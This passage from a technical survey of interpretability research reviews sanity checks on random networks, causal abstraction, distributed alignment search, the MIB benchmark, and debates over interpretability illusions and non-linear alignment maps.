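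Researchers have also applied the check to other kinds of models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to models that locate objects in pictures. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, reports that both of its heat-map methods passed. In both papers, as with the new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, researchers used the check to evaluate heat maps, so there is better evidence that it has guided evaluation than design.

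The condition has a better record of exposing bad methods than any other formal idea discussed so far. Two methods already in use failed it, other groups adopted it, and the result for ordinary photographs has held up against criticism.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activations of five versions:

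- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the learned embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token appears.

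A language model then described 100 randomly chosen units from each autoencoder. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, the yes-or-no test on highlighted words. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random versions differed more for the smallest models.

Guided BackProp produced the same heat map for both networks, but the autoencoders produced different units and descriptions, and only their scores were alike. The result therefore counts against the scores, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing the model learned.

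A random network still turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of activations, which may be all an autoencoder needs to find a unit for that word. One unit from a model with random weights and learned embeddings responded to "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. A judge can easily confirm such a description, although the unit involves little or no learned computation. The control removes the consistent patterns, so its descriptions fail.

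Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they calculated the entropy of each unit's activity over tokens. This entropy is 0 bits for a unit that responds to one token and 2 bits for a unit that responds equally to four. It rose in later layers of trained models, as units responded to more varied words, but tended to stay low in random models.

Earlier results also offer some support for autoencoders. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that description scores did distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders recovered the structure of chess games much better from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual, because useful concepts often correspond to rare words.

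Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. The encoder determines when each unit is active, and the decoder stores the direction that the unit adds to the activations. The researchers froze one or the other at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. In the main comparisons, these constrained autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out concepts such as sentiment with a single unit, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its residents speak French.

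The close match comes mainly from the decoders that could move, which are less random than they sound. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to that start. By comparison, two random directions in the main model tested typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Scores were mostly lower when a part was completely frozen. They were about 0.57 to 0.63 on editing facts, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of units had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

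Their experiment with artificial data is more convincing because they knew the right answer. They generated activations from 3,200 features, some much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues call this a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs". They suggest that anyone proposing a new autoencoder show that it clearly beats the frozen versions.

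### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan has so many points that some will match by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more serious form. It cites cases where heat maps, autoencoders, circuit searches and even causal abstraction produced plausible-looking explanations of random networks.

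Their proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, inferred from a limited number of runs of the model. Researchers should then report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. For example, they can repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and count the number $k$ that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

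With 20 random networks, none of which does as well, it is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random versions of the network. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. In another model, the final layers beat them at predicting the locations of places. So the test rejected some claims and supported others, as a useful test should. When a probe fails the test, it gives no evidence that training put the information in that layer. The information may still be there, since much of it may already be present in the input words.

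Researchers who study probes had been making such comparisons since about 2018, before the framework was proposed. The framework makes them a general requirement, and separates them from a harder problem that comparisons with random networks don't solve. The problem is that an explanation may not be identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does one containing only $B$. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because they are the same size.

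An intervention can show that both small circuits are incomplete, whereas better uncertainty estimates won't help us choose between them. If someone sets $A$ to 0 while the input is 1, the network still outputs 1 because of $B$, but the circuit containing only $A$ outputs 0. The same experiment on $B$ rules out the circuit containing only $B$, which leaves the one containing both neurons.

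## Causal abstraction and the methods built from it

Setting $A$ to 0 worked as a test because the incomplete circuit and the network responded differently to the same change. Causal abstraction ruled out a proposed explanation of the toy network in the same way. It defines a good explanation as one that responds to such changes as the network does.

The definition comes from the general study of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. To intervene on a variable, a researcher replaces its equation with a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on that variable. A neural network is a causal model with a variable for each neuron, and an ordinary algorithm is one with a variable for each intermediate result.

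### When a simple model describes a detailed one

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) asked when one causal model counts as a higher-level description of another. In one of their examples, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign that can run two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement and each vote. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the votes with three totals, one for each group of 33 similar voters. A function $\tau$ translates low-level states into high-level ones by adding up the votes in each group.

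Some interventions survive the translation. Fixing all 33 votes in a group so that 20 are in favour corresponds to fixing the group's total at 20. But fixing a single vote as "yes" has no counterpart, because the total could still be anything from 1 to 33. Let $\omega_\tau$ be the rule that gives each low-level intervention its high-level counterpart, where it has one. The central condition is that for all background circumstances $u$ and every allowed intervention $Y \leftarrow y$,

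$$\tau\bigl(M_L(u,\, Y \leftarrow y)\bigr) = M_H\bigl(\tau_U(u),\, \omega_\tau(Y \leftarrow y)\bigr).$$

Here $M_L$ and $M_H$ give the states that the two models end up in, and $\tau_U$ translates the background circumstances. The equation requires that intervening on the votes and then adding them up (the left side) gives the same result as intervening directly on the totals (the right side).

Every high-level state must also correspond to at least one low-level state. Constructive abstraction is the stricter version that researchers later applied to neural networks. It requires each high-level variable to summarise a separate group of low-level variables, and every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart.

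These details matter because looser definitions can relate models with different causal structures. The definition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017 let people choose how to match interventions separately from how they matched states. Beckers and Halpern consider one model in which $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and another in which the two are independent. The only allowed interventions set $X_1$ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. If "set $X_1$ to 1" is matched with "set both to 1", each model qualifies as a transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link between the variables. Beckers and Halpern prevent this by deriving the intervention map $\omega_\tau$ from the state map $\tau$.

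### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the definition to neural networks and explained it with a simple example. A network receives three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$, stores it at some location $L$, and then adds $c$. Checking the network's answers can't confirm this, because a network that computed $b + c$ first would give the same answers.

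An interchange intervention can test it. The researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and saves the activations at $L$. They then run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activations at $L$ with the saved ones. In the algorithm, the matching change sets $S$ to 4 + 5 = 9. The base input still supplies $c = 3$, so the algorithm predicts 12.

If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. An output of 6, the ordinary answer for the base input, would instead suggest that the network doesn't use $L$, and 15 would suggest that $L$ holds the entire sum. If $L$ held only $a$, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

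For the hypothesis to hold exactly, the network $N$ and the algorithm $C$ must agree for every base input $x$ and every source input $x'$:

$$N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = C_{S \leftarrow x'}(x).$$

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so this takes a million experiments, plus a similar set for the location that stores $c$. With $n$ inputs, the formula for interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{x,\,x'}\bigl[\,N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = C_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)\,\bigr],$$

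where the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the network actually starts with $b + c$ and keeps only $a$ at $L$. After a swap it outputs $a' + b + c$, while the algorithm predicts $a' + b' + c$. These match only when $b = b'$, one time in ten, so a network that adds perfectly has an IIA of 10%. A wrong hypothesis can score much higher. The failed proposal about the toy network with two middle neurons scored 94%, because most swaps there don't change the output. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid special attention in their experiments to swaps that should change the answer.

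Those experiments used BERT on artificial sentence pairs full of words like "every", "some" and "not". The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. BERT got 88% right, and an older kind of network got 46%. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results. The researchers took 1,000 examples and looked for the largest subset on which every swap between two examples gave the predicted output. For most steps of the algorithm, BERT matched it on a substantial subset, while the older network's subsets were much smaller. Probes found information about the objects of the two sentences at nearly every location, but swaps showed that BERT used it at only a few.

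### Distributed alignment search

Testing one location after another is slow, and it assumes that each variable has its own neurons. The toy network shows what can go wrong. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each input is spread over both neurons. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues showed that rotating the activations back separates them:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2.$$

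Apart from rounding, $y_1$ equals the first input and $y_2$ the second. The experiment that ruled out the earlier proposal now succeeds. On the base input (0, 1), copying in $y_1$ from a run on (1, 1) changes the rotated values to (1, 1). Rotating them back gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, so the total is 0.08 and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. All sixteen experiments now match the algorithm's predictions. The earlier proposal had the right algorithm but wrongly matched its variables to single neurons.

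In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, and chooses a layer and how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables should occupy.
2. The procedure starts from a random rotation $R$ and applies it to the activations from a base run and a source run.
3. It replaces the chosen dimensions of the rotated base activations with those from the source, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its calculation.
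4. It compares the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjusts $R$ to reduce the difference.

If $h(x)$ stands for the activations on input $x$, and $P$ keeps the chosen dimensions and sets the rest to zero, the activations after the swap are

$$h' = R^{-1}\bigl((I - P)\,R\,h(x) + P\,R\,h(x')\bigr).$$

Training looks for the rotation that minimises

$$\sum_{x,\,x'} \text{CE}\bigl(N_{h \leftarrow h'}(x),\; C_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)\bigr),$$

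where CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. Only the rotation changes during training. The network and the algorithm stay as they were.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that takes four objects as input and outputs "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The natural algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for a search over groups of ordinary neurons. In a second test, BERT classified pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again reached 100%, for an algorithm that records whether the sentences contain a negation and whether one word implies the other. The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to learn the alignments.

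The two perfect scores reflected different kinds of representation. A second rotation was meant to split each stored relation into the items it relates. In the small network this failed (51%, about chance), so the network apparently stores whether two objects match without storing which objects they are. In BERT it nearly succeeded, at 97% to 98%, which showed that the apparent record of whether one word implies the other was a record of the two words themselves. An IIA of 100% didn't reveal this, and finding it required another hypothesis and another search.

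DAS can also find patterns in untrained networks. It couldn't raise IIA above chance on small random networks, but scores rose when the middle layers were far larger than the input, because a larger network has more accidental structure for the search to exploit.

### The test on Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, so researchers don't have to run a separate search for each possible number. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

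Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The table gives the highest IIA for each and the approximate score from a random rotation.

| What the algorithm stores | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
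| The two limits, as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms did at least as well as expected from Alpaca's own accuracy. The other two scored only about halfway between a random rotation and that accuracy, or a little less. This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with the limits and doesn't measure the price's distance from the midpoint. It doesn't show which of the first two algorithms is the better explanation. The one that checks a single limit scored slightly higher, but it describes less of what Alpaca does.

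The alignments also scored well in new conditions. An alignment learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the best score only to 0.83. These checks are important because Boundless DAS reached 69% on a model with random weights, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but that model's score fell to zero on every robustness check. A low score on a trained model proves less than a high one, since the variable may be there in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm.

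### Which came first

*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, dates the formal definition of causal abstraction to 2018. Beckers and Halpern posted their paper that December and published it in 2019. DAS followed in 2023, and its objective rewards agreement under matching interventions, so at first sight the definition seems to have led to the method.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) had already introduced interchange interventions in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They ran about 7 million of these swaps at one location in BERT and found that it matched a simple algorithm on several subsets of the data, the largest with 98 of the 2,678 examples. Their equation, which sets the network's output after a swap equal to the algorithm's, is essentially the same as the one in the 2021 paper. But they didn't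 cite Beckers and Halpern, and they described their method as "not yet formally grounded". Their formal inspiration was Thomas Icard's 2017 observation that algorithms can be treated as causal models.

Icard co-authored the 2021 paper, which used constructive abstraction to justify the experiments. That December, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used interchange interventions as a training signal to teach a network to follow a chosen algorithm. DAS reuses this kind of objective but freezes the network and trains the alignment.

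The group already had the interchange intervention when they adopted the 2018 definition, so the definition didn't produce it. The definition did give them an account of what a complete set of successful swaps would prove, and it made the alignment, which DAS searches for, an explicit part of the claim. The rotation didn't come from the definition either. Geiger and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Paul Smolensky's work on neural representations in the 1980s, and that idea conflicts with the rule that each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level ones. DAS can also be described without the definition. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls it a form of activation patching in a transformed basis.

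Causal theory guided the design of DAS, since its objective is defined in terms of matching interventions. The case that Beckers and Halpern's definition in particular guided it is weaker, because the central equation came before the group's use of that definition.

### One language for existing methods

The definition of causal abstraction did not at first cover the variables DAS finds, which are spread over overlapping sets of neurons. Geiger and colleagues later extended it to cover them in the framework paper, *Causal Abstraction*. The paper also restates other people's methods in terms of causal abstraction. Its first version, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), covered LIME and explanations based on circuits, among others. The journal version, published in May 2025, also covers sparse autoencoders, activation steering and causal scrubbing (a test for claims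 about circuits).

Each restatement identifies a simple causal model that the method implicitly uses. For causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen component, the model is a chain of three variables: input, component and output. An autoencoder translates activations into a new set of variables, as the rotation in DAS does, but it learns the translation without the proposed algorithm that DAS uses.

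These restatements were useful in practice because they treat neurons, rotated dimensions and autoencoder units as ways of dividing up the same activations, so researchers can give all three the same test. They don't show that the theory guided the older methods.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built that test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), and explicitly adopted the framework to do it. *MIB* has 23 authors from a dozen institutions. It fixes the tasks, the models and the inputs for each swap, and scores new entries on a private test set for two public leaderboards. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

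One track compares methods for finding circuits. Let $m$ measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer to the one that the swapped-in input would call for. The score for a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ is

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. If the full network scores 5, the ablated one 1 and the circuit 4, then $f$ is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits of many sizes, so that a method can't win through a lucky choice of size. They then report two summaries, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is the average of $f$, which rewards finding components that help the model do the task. The other is the average distance between $f$ and 1, which rewards matching the model's behaviour, including its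 weaknesses.

The best method overall estimates the importance of each connection with integrated gradients. For the sentence task in GPT-2, its average distance from 1 was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The 2017 axioms helped to shape this method, which is now useful for finding circuits, although Mueller and colleagues value it for its accuracy as an approximation and don't appeal to the axioms. Measuring the effect of each connection exactly was not always better. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, another small model. The exact method is so slow that the researchers gave it fewer examples, and testing connections one at a time can miss their combined effects.

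The other track uses causal abstraction directly. Each entry proposes where a model stores a variable, and the benchmark usually scores the proposal by IIA. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If a method has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying the stored value from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with several alternatives. One learns which ordinary neurons to swap, another learns which autoencoder units to swap, and the crudest swaps all the activations at a location. The table shows average IIA over all layers for some of the Llama-3.1 8B results, with the best layer in brackets.

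| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder units | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carried digit | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Country a city is in | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |

DAS had a higher average than neurons in 17 of the 18 comparisons scored by IIA. The exception was the carried digit in Gemma-2, where every method was at chance. The model may not carry digits at all, or it may store them in a way that these methods can't isolate. The best-layer scores are less one-sided. When the variable is the answer itself, swapping all the activations can score 100% because it copies the answer along with everything else.

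DAS had an advantage in this comparison. It is the only one of these methods that uses the proposed algorithm to build its features, and it is trained on the same objective used for scoring. One of its inventors also helped lead the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues call its win unsurprising and treat its score as an upper limit for the other methods.

The comparison between neurons and autoencoder units is fairer, because the same procedure chooses which ones to swap. Autoencoder units had a lower average score in all 16 comparisons, and at the best layer they were ahead in only three, by a single point each time. Researchers use autoencoders largely because they expect the units to match meaningful concepts better than neurons do, but the units didn't do so for these variables. The result covers only two models, publicly available autoencoders and variables the researchers chose in advance,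 so autoencoders may still be useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. Still, a score derived from a formal definition did expose a weakness in a popular method.

Other researchers have taken up both IIA and the benchmark. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses IIA to test whether a network has only one correct explanation. In late 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, based a community competition on the benchmark. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined several methods for finding circuits. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries that replaced the rotation with more flexible, non-linear methods did substantially better at locating variables. That could mean that models store some variables in ways a rotation can't separate, but a flexible enough alignment map can also make a wrong algorithm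 appear to fit.

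## What causal abstraction leaves undecided

Even a rotation, the least flexible kind of alignment map that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns, can make a wrong account of a network appear to fit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies the simplest case, where DAS copies a single direction (one weighted combination of activations) from one run into another. It shows that the copy can produce exactly the predicted output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

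### The dormant pathway

Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. An input $x$ sets three middle units to $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3.$$

The number travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds the number but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is zero for every input.

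On an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). Copying $h_3$ from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. If a researcher instead copies the value along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the output is also 5. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the copy adds 2 to both. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The copied direction looks like where the network stores its input, although $h_3$ never changed. The disconnected unit $h_1$ supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant unit $h_2$ carried it to the output.

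Makelov and colleagues then found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark later included. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that some attention heads, which move information between words, record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this record to pick the other name. Between these two sets of heads is an MLP layer, a block of ordinary neurons, that seemed to contribute almost nothing. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that layer that appeared to carry the record.

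The table shows the effect of copying various internal values from the model's run on a sentence with the names in the opposite order. The middle column gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

| What was copied | Fall in preference | Answers switched |
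|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer depends heavily on a part that can't affect the output, and the one in the residual stream doesn't. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything after it, so for those rows they removed whatever the three main name-picking heads can't read.)

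Such directions are probably common. The MLP layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later, though activations can still differ between inputs along them. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such a direction can exist even if the layer has learned nothing about names.

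The finding also explained why, as other researchers had shown, a popular method for editing a fact in a language model works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention on one direction, so it too can work through a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

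### The reply from the inventors of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that the phenomenon is common but object to calling it an illusion. They argue that inputs naturally make activations vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so a good representation will often have a disconnected part. If so, a test that removes the disconnected part and checks whether the effect weakens can reject good explanations along with bad ones.

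They try to show this with the three-unit network. Raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the $h_3$ direction is partly disconnected. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this shortened direction moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the $h_3$ direction counts as an illusion even though it is obviously the correct one.

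The result depends on using the shortened direction without rescaling it. Copying along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The test still fails after rescaling because the network has only one output. Once the disconnected part is removed, every direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder, so the supposedly illusory direction passes too. We therefore can't use the toy network to judge whether the test works. The general point about good representations doesn't depend on this network, and neither do the GPT-2 results, where the layer has 768 outputs and the test did separate the two directions.

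The reply's other objections are about evidence. In their own work on causal abstraction, Wu and colleagues measure success by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. A large fall in the model's preference for a name can leave its answer unchanged. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the intervention lowers that to 0.5025, its preference has halved but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the fall in preference, arguing that several components usually share a job, so one that reliably removes half the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Both points are reasonable, and the second is hard to dismiss when the intervention is on a single direction in a single layer.

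The criticism is stronger for a second experiment, which used DAS to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It trained each direction on one pair of facts, so the direction could simply learn to return the other run's answer. Almost any network will match an algorithm that does that, and the direction would probably fail on other facts.

The shared vocabulary did help. Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, close to the original figures. Both sides also agree roughly where the record of the names first appears. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, had helped write parts of the paper it criticises and is a named author of the version published in 2024.

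The definition of causal abstraction can't settle whether a change that works through a dormant pathway reveals something the network contains or creates something new, because it compares only outcomes, not the pathways that produce them. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that rotating the three units of their toy network makes the "illusory" direction take the role of $h_3$. Their case rests on other knowledge about language models: heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs, most components contribute little to any one task, and it would be odd for training to produce features that exactly cancel each other out. These are good reasons to distrust the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer, but none of them comes from the definition of causal abstraction.

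### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map doesn't have to be a rotation. They allowed any invertible function that turns a layer's activations into the same number of new variables, and otherwise kept the swap used in DAS. Their theorem is that for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some map of this kind makes the network's output match the algorithm's after every swap. It needs five assumptions:

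- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite pieces of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer results from some setting of the activations.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network gets the task right.

Each of these is plausible for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for an untrained language model of the usual design, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

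An example shows why the theorem is true. A network adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, starting with $b + c$, but someone wants to show that it starts with $S = a + b$. Because every input has its own pattern of activations, the map can identify the digits from the pattern, put $a + b$ in one slot, and keep the identity of the input in another. Copying the first slot from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) combines $S = 9$ with the identity of (1, 2, 3), for which the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. The inverse map has to turn this combination back into activations, and any that make the rest of the network output 12 will do. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and the first leaves enough room to give every combination its own. The full proof repeats this layer by layer.

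So the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce the required answers. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't prove that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### What the maps learned

In practice, Sutter and colleagues could often learn such a map. They first returned to one of the original test cases for DAS, a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. With rotations, IIA for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the stored relations are easiest to find in the earlier layers. With a more flexible map, itself a small invertible neural network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer supported that conclusion. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with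 random weights.

They then used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the same kind of task with two names. The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. At every size, a flexible map reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task even with full training, but flexible maps also aligned them with the algorithm, though somewhat less accurately. These cases violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond what the theorem covers.

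The results over the course of training are more encouraging. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly both before and after that point, so its score doesn't show when the model learned. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. As a model learns a task, then, a simpler map is enough to find the algorithm in it, and how complex the map has to be may be better evidence than the IIA.

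Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify a rule such as trusting an algorithm only if a simple map finds it, though they share the intuition behind it. Rotations, too, may be doing some of the task, since they sometimes achieved an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy. Researchers who train probes to read information from activations had argued for years about how powerful a probe should be without agreeing.

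Another check is to test the learned maps on new inputs. They worked on new sentences, but IIA was low when those sentences contained names that were absent from training. If a map captures something the model really uses to track names, it should also work for new names.

### Two stories about one sum

Requiring simple maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Suppose a network holds $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate neurons and adds all three in one step. If we group the first two neurons and copy their values from another run, the network outputs $a' + b' + c$, which matches an algorithm that starts with $a + b$. If we group the last two instead, the network matches an algorithm that starts with $b + c$ just as well. Both hypotheses get an IIA of 100% without any rotation, even though the network doesn't compute either sum first.

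The reverse happens in the three-unit network, where one algorithm (store the number, then output it) fits in two different places. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues documented that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several parts of it.

The two explanations of the sum agree on every ordinary input, and each correctly predicts the effect of its own swaps, so a person who only wants to control the output can use either. But both are wrong about which addition the network does first, so they would mislead someone who wants to know that.

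### Does every network implement every algorithm?

Philosophers have had a version of this argument for decades. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that on a loose enough account of what it takes to run a program, nearly any physical object runs nearly any program. A common response was to require that the object's parts also have the right causes and effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that causal abstraction already includes this requirement, and that Sutter and colleagues have shown it isn't enough.

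They accept the result. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some translation of its variables makes the two match, however strange the translation. Such a match gives control, at least in principle, because anyone who has the translation can change one of the algorithm's variables and get the predicted effect. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

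Geiger and colleagues give an example of a circuit that takes two pairs of objects and stores whether the first pair matches, along with the final answer, which it computes in one step from all four objects. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but that can be recovered by comparing the two stored facts. A translation therefore exists under which the circuit implements the familiar algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements this algorithm, though many people would not, but they say the algorithm is a bad explanation of how the circuit works.

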